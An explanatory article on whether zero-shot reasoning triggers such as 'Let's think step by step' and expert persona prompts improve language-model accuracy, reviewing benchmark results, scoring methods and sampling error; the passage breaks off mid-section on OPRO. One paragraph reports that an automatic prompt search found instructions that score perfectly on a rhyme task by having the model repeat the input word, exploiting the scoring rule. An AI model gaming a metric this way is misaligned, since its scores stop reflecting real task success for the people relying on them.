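# Zero-shot reasoning triggers and expert personas: what they do to the accuracy of language models

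## What trigger phrases and persona prompts are, and how accuracy is scored

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. The input is called the prompt, and users have collected many ways of wording it to get better answers. Two of the easiest are the trigger phrase and the persona prompt. A trigger phrase is a short fixed sentence, most famously "Let's think step by step", that a user adds so that the model writes out reasoning before its answer. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought. A persona prompt assigns the model a role, such as "You are a lawyer". The role is an expert persona if its expertise matches the subject of the question.

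Trigger phrases and persona prompts take one line of typing and fit almost any question, which explains much of their popularity but doesn't show that they make answers more accurate. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,565 papers and catalogued 58 text-based prompting techniques, including these two. It reports large gains in mathematics and reasoning from chain-of-thought prompting. It reports that role prompts improve open-ended writing and, "in some cases", benchmark accuracy.

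### How a model continues a prompt

A model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until it reaches a stopping point. A user can therefore set a task by writing a text whose natural continuation is the answer. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed how well this works with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Developers have since added training on human preferences so that models follow instructions instead of merely extending a document. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe this training for GPT-4 in *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models*.

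Chat products split the prompt into messages. The system prompt comes first and holds the application developer's standing instructions, and the user's question follows. OpenAI now calls the system prompt the developer message for many of its models, and its *Prompt engineering* guide explains that the models give this message priority over what the user writes.

Personas usually go in the system prompt, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends putting them there, saying that a role focuses the model's behavior and tone. An earlier Anthropic documentation page claimed that a role could "significantly boost" performance in work like legal analysis or financial modeling. The current advice on roles makes no claim about accuracy.

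Brown and colleagues also defined terms for prompts by the number of examples they contain. A few-shot prompt includes worked examples of the task, typically 10 to 100 in their tests. A one-shot prompt has one example, and a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction. The model's parameters stay the same in all three cases. Examples can improve accuracy. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

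Chain-of-thought prompting began as a few-shot method, in which the examples contained full worked solutions for the model to imitate. A trigger phrase gets a similar result zero-shot, but without examples to show the model how to format its answer, the answer can take almost any form.

### One problem, four prompts

*Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems* (Roy and Roth, 2016) includes a problem about a bookcase that is a useful test case. Reworded, it reads, "Gwen keeps 9 books on every shelf. She has 2 kinds of book, filling 3 shelves with mysteries and 5 with picture books. How many books does she own?" The answer is (3 + 5) × 9 = 72, and the 2 is a distractor.

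The table puts the question four ways. The continuations are illustrations of what an older chat model, one without built-in reasoning, tends to write.

| Version | Words added to the problem | Typical continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | "Give only the final number." | "72", or a bare wrong number such as "32" |
| Trigger phrase | "Let's think step by step." | "There are 3 + 5 = 8 shelves. Each holds 9 books, so 8 × 9 = 72." |
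| Persona prompt | "You are a mathematics teacher. Give only the final number." | A bare number again |
| Trigger and persona | "Let's think step by step as a mathematics teacher." | The same working in a more explanatory voice: "First we count the shelves..." |

With the direct prompt, the model has to produce 72 without first writing down the 8. This handicaps weaker models. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on grade-school math problems. It solved 20.6% of the test questions when trained on full written solutions and 5.2% when trained to output only the answer.

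The persona row depends heavily on the rest of the prompt. Without the instruction to give only a number, a model told to act as a "teacher" may well explain its answer, and so produce a chain of thought. A test that compares this longer answer with a terse baseline cannot separate the effect of the role from the effect of the working. The last row has a similar problem, because an expert trigger (a trigger phrase with a profession added) needs to be compared with the plain trigger phrase, not with a direct prompt.

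The position of the phrase has changed too. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) placed "Let's think step by step" at the start of the answer, and the model continued from there. Developers call this prefilling. Anthropic stopped supporting it for the model's final reply with its Claude 4.6 models, and requests that use it now return an error. On those models and later ones, the phrase can only be given as an instruction, so testing it there is a slightly different experiment from the one that made it famous.

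### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is trained to reason at length before answering, without being asked. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide written for its o3 and o4-mini generation, advises users to leave "think step by step" out of their prompts, because these models already reason internally and the phrase can sometimes hurt performance.

According to Anthropic's current guide, built-in reasoning is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, though the model may skip it for easy questions. The guide keeps step-by-step prompting as a fallback for models with built-in reasoning turned off. It warns that the newest models might decline a request to write out their reasoning in the reply.

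This changes what a direct prompt measures. A 2022 model given a direct prompt answered without reasoning, but a reasoning model often reasons at length before answering, even without a trigger phrase. In that case, testing a trigger phrase compares reasoning plus the phrase with reasoning alone. Accuracy figures for trigger phrases therefore mean little unless the model is named.

### From text to a score

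To score an arithmetic question, the tester compares the model's final number with the correct one. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a benchmark collection, only an exact match counts. But a model that reasons first may write "3 + 5 = 8" before giving its answer, 72, so a program has to identify which number is the answer, a step called answer extraction.

Kojima and colleagues extracted the final answer with a second request. They sent the question and the reasoning back to the model, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number in the reply, so "probably 375 and 376" would be scored as 375. For multiple choice, they took the first capital letter. In one of their examples, the model answered "B, C, and D" when asked what is necessary for getting in shape. Under the first-letter rule that counts as B, which happens to be correct.

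Other testers skip the second request and search the model's text directly for the answer. Schulhoff and colleagues note that these searches usually take the first match, but that the last match may be better when the text contains a chain of thought. In the bookcase example, a search for the first number would return 3.

The wording used to extract a final answer can greatly change the measured effect of a trigger phrase. Kojima and colleagues ran their zero-shot tests on OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with two extraction wordings. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the baseline without the trigger phrase scored 12.7% with "The answer (Yes or No) is" and 54.3% with "The answer is". Random guessing would get about half right, so the lower score presumably reflects replies with no usable yes or no. With the trigger phrase, the scores were 54.8% and 52.3%, so the phrase raised accuracy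 by 42 points with the first wording and lowered it by 2 with the second. Their headline result, a rise from 17.7% to 78.7% on the MultiArith arithmetic set, depended much less on the wording. The gain was 61 points with one wording and 57 with the other.

Multiple-choice questions can also be scored without generating text, using the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using the probability of the correct letter as the score, so a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 earns 0.7 of a point. This removes the randomness of sampling a single answer, but it works only if the answer is the first thing the model writes. It therefore suits direct prompts but not trigger phrases, which make the model write out its reasoning first. A study that scores direct prompts by probability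 and trigger phrases by generated text changes both the prompt and the scoring method.

Multiple choice also has a floor. Blind guessing scores 25% with four options and 10% with ten.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

A setting called temperature controls how a model picks each token from the probabilities when it generates text. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1, they have probabilities of roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1. Always picking the top token is called greedy decoding.

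Greedy decoding is convenient because a rerun should give the same answers, and Kojima and colleagues used it throughout. Miller advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce noise, since doing so can change the score. For example, if a model's chances of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly at T = 1 are spread evenly between one third and one, its average score is 67%. Under greedy decoding, it always gets the questions above one half right and those below wrong, which raises the average to 75% without any improvement in the model. Miller suggests instead asking each question several times at the normal temperature and averaging the results.

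### The common benchmarks

Four question sets come up again and again in research on these prompts:

- GSM8K contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues, who built it, estimate that under 2% of the problems have serious errors.
- MultiArith contains 600 shorter arithmetic problems that need more than one operation. Roy and Roth assembled the set, and *The Gap of Semantic Parsing* (2018), a survey of the field, traces the problems to a website of school worksheets.
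- MMLU tests knowledge across 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law and medicine, with four options per question.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with up to ten options and more questions that require reasoning.

### Sampling error

Kojima and colleagues reported no error bars because, they said, greedy decoding leaves no randomness. But the choice of questions is also a source of chance, and a different set of 600 arithmetic problems would have produced a somewhat different score even with a deterministic model.

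Miller's way of handling this is to treat the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. If the model gets a fraction p of them right, each question is a 0 or a 1 with variance p(1 − p). Averaging over n questions divides that variance by n, and the square root gives the standard error of the score:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a score of 55% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 52% to 58%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, so it is about 3.1 points with 250 questions and 0.8 points with 4,000.

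The formula assumes that the questions are independent. But many reading tests ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. Miller found that on one such test, DROP, the correct standard error was about three times what the formula gave.

When two prompts are compared, each score has its own standard error. If the scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, or about 1.4 times either error when the two are similar. Suppose a direct prompt scores 55% on 1,000 questions and a persona prompt scores 58% on a different 1,000. The difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly −1 to +7 points, and the persona may have had no effect. By the same calculation, the 61-point gain on MultiArith has a standard error of about 2.3 points,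 so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Most prompt studies test both prompts on the same questions, so the two scores are not independent. A paired test, which compares the prompts question by question, usually gives a smaller error.

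## The first tests of "Let's think step by step"

Hobbyists discovered chain-of-thought prompting before researchers measured it. According to Gwern Branwen's *NN Inner Monologue* (2021), GPT-3 users noticed in July 2020 that the model failed most simple multiplication problems but could solve them if the user set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked out the answer step by step. Some of these users had access through OpenAI's API and others through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3.

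Zachary Robertson's *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* (2020) is one of the surviving records. Robertson wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion. This took a long series of questions, hints and corrections, and eventually two separate conversations, one to return the first number in the list and another to keep the running total. GPT-3 still got larger additions wrong, and Robertson reported almost quitting several times. The Atlantic covered the post in April 2026 as an early case of AI reasoning. The post contains no scores, though, and a person steered GPT-3 throughout. One commenter warned that people would tend to share demonstrations that hid how much of the work the human did, but said Robertson's did this only a little.

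### A phrase without a score

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, brought these experiments into the research literature and credited the users who had posted them. They argued that a model forced to answer with its first token lacks the scratch paper a person taking the same test would get. They also warned that if the answer comes too early, any reasoning written after it can only rationalize that answer.

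Robertson had steered GPT-3 by hand, which is impractical for a benchmark of a thousand questions. Reynolds and McDonell thought one general sentence might work instead, and among their suggestions was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." One of their two examples was to find f(f(3)) where f(x) = x × x. GPT-3 wrote 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and answered 27, but f(3) is 9, so the correct answer is f(9) = 81. The other was an analogy question from the SAT, the American college admissions test. GPT-3 listed four sensible steps and stopped without choosing an answer. The sentence made the model write in steps, but neither example shows it producing a correct answer, and Reynolds and McDonell never scored it on a set of questions.

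The researchers found a way to get an answer from free-form reasoning. After every token, their software computed how likely the model was to continue with "Thus, the correct answer is". When that probability peaked, the software inserted those words, and the model had to finish the sentence with an answer.

Reynolds and McDonell also tested a persona prompt on French-to-English translation. It gave the French phrase and continued, "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". They measured BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human translations. On two smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie, the persona prompt scored 26.5 and 32.9, against 15.9 and 18.7 for the zero-shot prompt from OpenAI's original GPT-3 paper. A prompt with no role, just the labels "French:" and "English:", scored 23.5 and 33.3. Reynolds and McDonell noticed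 that with OpenAI's prompt the model often wrote another French sentence instead of attempting a translation. Most of the persona's gain probably came from making the task clear, which the two labels did about as well.

### Worked examples

In January 2022 a team at Google published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which reported the first large set of scores for chain-of-thought prompting. The team kept the ordinary few-shot format and changed only the examples. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. In the standard prompt, the example's answer is just "The answer is 11." In the chain-of-thought prompt, the answer first explains that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The team wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight on four sets of math word problems.

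With PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The prompt that reached 56.9% contained eight examples. The previous best was 55%, from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained on thousands of such problems and paired with a second model to pick out good solutions.

The gains varied by model and task. Models well below 100 billion parameters did no better with the worked examples, and some did worse because they wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Accuracy rose or fell only slightly on single-step problems, and it rose only minimally on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set about everyday situations.

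Wei and colleagues then ran controls on PaLM and on LaMDA, another Google model, to find out which part of the examples improved accuracy. One control replaced the reasoning with a row of dots as long as the required equation, to test whether having more tokens to compute with was enough. Another put the reasoning after the answer. Accuracy stayed close to the baseline in both cases, and the second result fits Reynolds and McDonell's warning about early verdicts. Examples that gave only an equation barely improved accuracy on GSM8K but helped on problems of one or two steps, where the equation follows directly from the question.

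The team also read 50 solutions in which LaMDA reached the right answer to a GSM8K problem, and found that the reasoning was sound in all but two. Of 50 wrong solutions, 46% were nearly right, with a minor mistake such as a calculation error or a missing step.

The study did not include a test without examples. Its baseline was few-shot prompting, so it could not separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of being shown how to reason.

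### Two requests for every question

Kojima and colleagues, from the University of Tokyo and Google, ran that test in May 2022. They replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step", and used it unchanged on twelve sets of questions. Their method takes two requests per question. If M(...) stands for the text that the model writes after a given prompt, then:

reasoning = M(question + trigger phrase)

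answer = M(question + trigger phrase + reasoning + answer phrase)

The direct prompt skips the first request:

answer = M(question + answer phrase)

The answer phrase varies with the type of question. For questions with five options, it is "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". Few-shot prompts don't need the second request, because the examples already show the model how to end its response.

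In one MultiArith problem, Adam buys 2 boxes of chocolate candy and 5 boxes of caramels, with 4 pieces in each box. After the trigger phrase, text-davinci-002 worked out 2 × 4 = 8, 5 × 4 = 20 and 8 + 20 = 28, then hit the 128-token limit that Kojima and colleagues had set while it was restating the result. The second request still returned 28. In another problem, Wendy sells 6 chocolate bars at $3 each. The model began setting up an equation with an unknown x but ran out of tokens before solving it, and the second request returned $12 instead of $18. Some of the errors under the trigger phrase therefore come from the token limit, not from bad reasoning.

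### Where the phrase helped

The table gives results for text-davinci-002. The "Direct" and "Trigger" columns use answer phrases fitted to each type of question, and the last column gives the gain when Kojima and colleagues used a plain "The answer is" instead.

| Question set | Questions | Direct | Trigger | Gain (points) | Gain with plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic, several steps) | 600 | 17.7% | 78.7% | +61.0 | +56.6 |
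| GSM8K (arithmetic, several steps) | 1,319 | 10.4% | 40.7% | +30.3 | +28.0 |
| AQUA-RAT (algebra, five options) | 254 | 22.4% | 33.5% | +11.1 | +9.5 |
| SVAMP (reworded arithmetic) | 1,000 | 58.8% | 62.1% | +3.3 | +5.0 |
| SingleEq (easy arithmetic) | 508 | 74.6% | 78.0% | +3.4 | 0.0 |
| AddSub (addition and subtraction) | 395 | 72.2% | 69.6% | −2.6 | −2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday situations) | 1,221 | 68.8% | 64.6% | −4.2 | −8.6 |
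| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 2,290 | 12.7% | 54.8% | +42.1 | −2.0 |
| Date Understanding | 369 | 49.3% | 67.5% | +18.2 | +28.2 |
| Shuffled Objects (who ends up with what) | 750 | 31.3% | 52.4% | +21.1 | +23.2 |
| Last Letters (join the last letters of four names) | 500 | 0.2% | 57.6% | +57.4 | not run |
| Coin Flip (is it still heads up?) | 500 | 12.8% | 91.4% | +78.6 | +34.0 |

The large gains came on questions that need several steps in order. SingleEq and AddSub questions mostly need one step, and the phrase made little difference on them. Kojima and colleagues counted SVAMP among their substantial gains, which overstates the result. If the two SVAMP scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +8 points. The evidence for a loss on CommonsenseQA is slightly stronger, with an interval of roughly −8 to −0.5 points.

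To explain that loss, the team read 50 of the wrong CommonsenseQA answers and attributed 62% of them to mistakes of common sense. The model also often failed to choose one option after reasoning through them all. Asked where David might be if he watched nesting birds through binoculars on vacation, it concluded that the answer was "(A) or (D)". The right answer was C, a forest. Under the first-letter rule, the model also got undeserved credit for some answers that named more than one option.

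The 42-point gain in the StrategyQA row is unreliable because it comes from a baseline that collapsed under one answer wording. The phrase probably had no effect there. The Coin Flip baseline also depended on the wording, scoring 12.8% with one and 53.8% with the other. But adding the phrase raised those scores to 91.4% and 87.8%, a gain of 34 points even over the better baseline. Writing down each step should help with this task, which requires keeping track of four people who may or may not turn over a coin.

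The trigger phrase, which needs no examples, made text-davinci-002 far more accurate than eight examples without reasoning did, but less accurate than eight examples with reasoning. The model scored 33.8% on MultiArith and 15.6% on GSM8K with the examples without reasoning, and 93.0% and 48.7% with the examples that included it. Adding the phrase to the examples with reasoning changed the scores to 92.8% and 51.5%.

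Worked examples have to suit the task, however. When Kojima and colleagues used commonsense examples for MultiArith, accuracy fell to 27.0%. The trigger phrase needs no such matching, which was their main argument for it.

### Larger and smaller models

Kojima and colleagues repeated some of the tests on PaLM. Adding the phrase raised accuracy from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith, from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K and from 23.4% to 36.1% on AQUA-RAT, but SVAMP stayed at 63.1%. On GSM8K, PaLM answered 7.7% of the questions correctly with both prompts and 52.1% incorrectly with both. It answered 35.3% correctly only with the phrase and 4.8% correctly only with the direct prompt, so the phrase corrected about seven answers for each one it made wrong. Some of those new errors weren't reasoning failures, because the phrase occasionally made PaLM output only line breaks.

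The trigger phrase did not help small models. Eleven of them, including GPT-2 and the smaller versions of GPT-3, scored between 1.3% and 4.3% on MultiArith with the direct prompt and between 1.3% and 3.7% with the trigger phrase. Instead of working through the problem, GPT-2 repeated one sentence about a boy eating cupcakes until it ran out of tokens. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, wrote "Step 1: Step 2: Step 3:" and continued past step 25 without putting anything in the steps.

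In Branwen's simple model of this, a language model that gets each of a problem's n steps right with probability P solves the whole problem with probability Pⁿ. For five steps, a P of 99% gives 95%, and a P of 90% gives 59%. A P of 50% gives about 3%, even if the language model writes out every step clearly.

Model size did not fully explain the gains. With the phrase, the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 improved from 3.3% to only 19.0% on MultiArith. Text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, improved from 8.0% to 47.8%, and text-davinci-002 reached 78.7%. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the two text-davinci models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of size, but it suggests that a trigger phrase works much better on models trained to follow instructions.

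### Sixteen phrasings

To see how much the exact words mattered, Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on the 600 MultiArith questions, all with text-davinci-002.

| Phrase | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | instructive | 78.7% |
| First, | instructive | 77.3% |
| Let's think about this logically. | instructive | 74.5% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | instructive | 72.2% |
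| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | instructive | 70.8% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | instructive | 70.3% |
| Let's think | instructive | 57.5% |
| Before we dive into the answer, | instructive | 55.7% |
| The answer is after the proof. | instructive | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | misleading | 18.8% |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | misleading | 18.7% |
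| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | misleading | 16.7% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | misleading | 9.3% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | irrelevant | 17.5% |
| Abrakadabra! | irrelevant | 15.5% |
| It's a beautiful day. | irrelevant | 13.1% |
| No phrase (direct prompt) | baseline | 17.7% |

None of the irrelevant phrases beat the baseline, which rules out the explanation that any extra sentence before the answer would help. Every phrase that prompted reasoning beat it by between 28 and 61 points, and the sentence that Reynolds and McDonell had left unscored scored 72.2%. The single word "First," came within 1.4 points of the best phrase. That gap is well within the sampling error for 600 questions, so the table gives no reason to think that "Let's think step by step" is special among the best few. Researchers soon wrote their own variants,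 including some for medical questions.

The detective phrase is an early test of a role inside a trigger phrase, and the role didn't help. The phrase scored 8.4 points below the plain one, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.5 to 13 points if the two scores are treated as independent. This doesn't show that the role caused the drop, because "Let's be realistic and think step by step" assigns no role and scored about the same, 70.8%. Adding any words may lower the score by a few points when the plain version already works. A detective also isn't an expert in school arithmetic, so the result is little evidence about the effect of a more relevant role, such as "Let's think like a mathematics teacher", which the team didn't try.

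The comparison also has a small flaw. Kojima and colleagues tested the nine instructive phrases in April and May 2022 and the seven others in August, on a model they could reach only through OpenAI's interface. If OpenAI had changed the model in between, the two groups of scores would not be strictly comparable. But the worst instructive phrase scored 27 points higher than the best of the others, a gap too wide for this to matter much.

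### What a single run can establish

Most of these numbers come from one model, run once with greedy decoding. They are enough to support the main finding because the gains on MultiArith and GSM8K are far larger than the sampling error, and the PaLM results show that the effect was not limited to text-davinci-002.

A single greedy run is not enough to establish the smaller differences, such as the order of the top few phrases or the gain on SVAMP. Accuracy also depends heavily on the decoding method. When Kojima and colleagues had PaLM write 40 chains of thought for each GSM8K question and took the most common final answer (self-consistency), accuracy with the trigger phrase rose from 43.0% to 70.1%, a gain nearly as large as the one from the phrase itself.

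The models may also have seen the test questions in training. OpenAI did not publish its training data, and Kojima and colleagues list this as a limitation. They think memorization is unlikely because the gains appeared in several large models and on several kinds of task. The low direct scores are also evidence against memorization, since a model that had memorized the answers to MultiArith should have scored better than 17.7% when asked for them directly. But it could still have memorized some worked solutions that only a prompt for reasoning would bring out.

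The accuracy levels in these first tests are now of historical interest. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) that models trained to reason are more accurate on reasoning tasks than models without that training. The strongest models now solve nearly all grade-school word problems without a trigger phrase, so adding one can hardly raise their scores on GSM8K or MultiArith.

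## Searching for a better phrase by hand and by machine

The 16 phrases that the Tokyo team tried were general, and the only profession among them was a detective. In July 2022, a Danish team tried wordings made for medicine. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022) compared 29 trigger phrases with a direct prompt on medical exam questions. Nine were expert triggers, such as "like a medical expert" or "like a doctor". Others asked for a style of reasoning, such as deductive or Bayesian, and a few mentioned medicine. Some of this wording later became the template for prompts that ask for reasoning "as a reliability engineer" about machine failures.

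### Thirty prompts on 100 questions

The questions came from the USMLE, the exam that doctors must pass to practice in the United States. Each one describes a patient in about a hundred words and offers four options. The model, text-davinci-002, answered the same 100 questions under all 30 prompts.

The direct prompt scored 39%, "Let's think step by step" 40%, and the same phrase with "like a medical expert" 43%. Two phrases tied for the highest score, 48%. One asked for a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The other was an inductive trigger, "Let's use step by step inductive reasoning", followed by a clause pointing out the "medical nature" of the question. The three lowest-scoring phrases were Bayesian or ranking-based, and two of them tied for last at 31%.

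The inductive trigger's nine-point gain over the direct prompt may be partly luck, because it was the best of 29 phrases, and in a group that size at least one usually scores well by chance. The more phrases a researcher tries, the more the best score overstates the quality of the winning phrase, which is known as the selection effect.

The 29 phrases averaged 41%. If every phrase had a true accuracy of 41%, each score on 100 questions would have a standard error of 4.9 points, and the best of 29 independent scores would average 51%, about two standard errors too high. The best phrases actually scored only 48%. The standard deviation of the 29 scores is about 4.7 points, almost exactly what chance alone would give.

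This comparison somewhat overstates the role of chance, because all the phrases were tested on the same questions. A hard batch of questions lowers all the scores together, so two phrases can differ in score only because of questions that the model answers correctly with one phrase and incorrectly with the other. Suppose any two equally good phrases differed in this way on 30 of the 100 questions. Chance would then produce a spread of about 3.9 points, not 4.9, and would account for roughly two thirds of the variance in the scores. Some phrases may therefore be better than others, but the order of the top ten is very weak evidence of which ones.

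Similar phrases scored very differently, which also suggests a lot of noise. The inductive trigger scored 48%, but without the clause about medicine it scored 37%. "Let's think step by step using deductive reasoning" scored 47%, and "Let's use step by step deductive reasoning" scored 34%. The four phrases with the word "inductive" averaged 41.8%, as did the five with "deductive". The nine expert triggers averaged 41.9%, against 40.6% for the other twenty.

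Liévin and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of each score at about 5 points, so they treated the whole top half of the list as reasonable candidates. They ran larger tests on five phrases: the plain phrase, the "medical expert" version and the top three.

### What happened to the winners

The table shows the results for the five phrases and the direct prompt on the 100 screening questions and on three full sets, again with text-davinci-002. MedMCQA contains questions from Indian medical entrance exams. PubMedQA contains yes, no or maybe questions about the abstracts of research papers, and each prompt includes the abstract.

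| Prompt | Screening (100) | USMLE test (1,273) | MedMCQA (1,000) | PubMedQA (500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 39% | 46.0% | 44.0% | 73.2% |
| Plain trigger phrase | 40% | 47.1% | 40.8% | 60.0% |
| Plain phrase, "like a medical expert" | 43% | 46.8% | 43.3% | 59.8% |
| Inductive trigger | 48% | 46.0% | 38.8% | 66.2% |
| "Differentiate", like a medical expert | 47% | 45.6% | 37.1% | 58.0% |
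| Differential diagnosis | 48% | 45.1% | 42.1% | 55.6% |

The plain phrase scored lowest of the five in the screening but highest on the full USMLE test, where one of the screening's two joint winners came last. The inductive trigger led the direct prompt by nine points in the screening, but the two tied on the full test. Even the full-test ranking means little, because all six scores are within two points of each other and each has a sampling error of 1.4 points.

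On the other two sets the direct prompt beat every trigger phrase. On MedMCQA it led the "medical expert" version by only 0.7 points, well within the error. On PubMedQA it led by 7 to 18 points, far too much for chance to explain in most rows. The answer to a PubMedQA question is usually in the abstract, so there is probably less to work out through a chain of thought and more opportunity to turn a correct reading into a wrong one. The inductive trigger was the best of the five phrases on PubMedQA but the second worst on MedMCQA, so it has no consistent advantage.

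The pattern was similar on Codex (code-davinci-002), an OpenAI model trained on code. On the USMLE test, the plain phrase scored 52.9% and the direct prompt 52.5%. On PubMedQA, the plain phrase scored only 53.4%, compared with 73.2% for the direct prompt.

A clinician on the team read 50 of the chains of thought that text-davinci-002 wrote for USMLE questions, 34 of which led to a wrong answer. Of these, 29 contained a reasoning error and 25 showed wrong or missing knowledge. Changing the phrase is unlikely to supply a fact that the model doesn't have. Nearly half of the 34 never settled on one option, and the team suspects that the model then defaulted to A or D.

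One case shows how arbitrary the differences can be. The question described a nine-year-old boy with leukemia and asked which factor most strongly indicated a poor prognosis. The correct answer was his cytogenetics, an abnormality in the chromosomes of his cancer cells. With the inductive trigger, the model chose this answer, although it had listed every factor as a bad sign in its reasoning. It answered incorrectly with the "medical expert" phrase, asserting that age was the most important factor.

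A majority vote over the direct prompt and the five trigger phrases scored 50.0% on the USMLE test, three percentage points above the best single prompt, but it scored below the direct prompt on the other two test sets.

There is some evidence that medical reasoning styles matter more when a question has no answer options. Nachane, Gramopadhye and colleagues (2024), in *Few shot chain-of-thought driven reasoning to prompt LLMs*, wrote worked examples in which a clinician narrows down the possible diagnoses as each new fact comes in, and compared them with examples that go through the options one at a time. On multiple-choice USMLE questions the clinical style was no better, scoring 40.6% against 41% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 50% against 52% on the 70B version. They then removed the options from 500 questions and had medical students judge the replies. The students agreed with 83% of the clinical-style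 replies from the 7B model and 56% of the others, but with the 70B model the gap was only 87% to 84%. The few-shot prompts contained several pages of examples, so the result does not show that a one-line trigger phrase would do the same.

### Automatic Prompt Engineer

If people cannot predict which phrase will work, a program could try many more of them. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, built such a program, called Automatic Prompt Engineer or APE. It looks for an instruction that makes a model perform a given task:

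1. A language model sees a few example inputs and outputs, in a short story about a friend who followed an instruction, and guesses what the instruction was. It makes 50 guesses by default.
2. The program gives each guess to the target model as a prompt and scores it on a small random sample of training questions.
3. It drops the low scorers and tests the rest on more questions.
4. It can also ask the language model for reworded versions of the best guesses and score those. This added little, so the team left it out by default.
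5. It returns the instruction with the highest score.

The search for a trigger phrase used a variant of this method. The team collected chains of thought that text-davinci-002 had written after "Let's think step by step" and threw out those that ended in wrong answers. APE then looked for a phrase beginning with "Let's" that made the remaining chains as probable as possible, rather than directly counting the right answers each phrase produced.

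The machine search produced a phrase that begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and adds that the purpose is to make sure the answer is right. With this phrase, text-davinci-002 scored 82.0% on MultiArith and 43.0% on GSM8K, up from 78.7% and 40.7% with "Let's think step by step". If the scores are treated as independent, the 95% intervals for these gains are about −1 to +8 points on MultiArith and −1.5 to +6 points on GSM8K. The new phrase improved accuracy on 6 of the 12 question sets that the Tokyo team had used, about as many as chance would predict. It may be slightly better than the original, but the evidence is weak.

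APE also showed that a search maximizes whatever the scoring rule rewards. One of its tasks was to name a word that rhymes with the input. Four of the five best instructions made the model repeat the input word, and they got perfect or near-perfect scores because the scoring rule counted a word as rhyming with itself. When Zhou and colleagues put examples of real rhymes into the prompt, the score of one of those instructions fell from 100% to 3%.

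In another test, the program searched for instructions that would make answers to trick questions about common misconceptions more informative. One of the ten best was a persona prompt telling the model it was "an expert on everything". With this prompt, 41% of text-davinci-002's answers were both true and informative. The ten instructions scored between 38% and 44%, and most assigned no role. One that asked for short, specific answers also scored 41%.

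### OPRO and the deep breath

APE mostly generates a batch of candidate phrases and picks one. OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting) uses the scores of earlier phrases to write better ones. Yang, Wang and colleagues developed it at Google DeepMind and described it in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023). One model, the optimizer, proposes phrases, and another, the scorer, answers questions with them.

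At each step, the optimizer receives a prompt with the 20 best phrases so far, sorted from worst to best with their scores, and three sample questions. Its task is to write a new phrase that scores as high as possible. It generates eight responses at a temperature of 1, so that the proposals vary. The scorer then tries each new phrase on a fixed 3.5% of the GSM8K training questions, about 260, and the results go into the next prompt. A full run takes 200 steps and tests up to 1,600 phrases.

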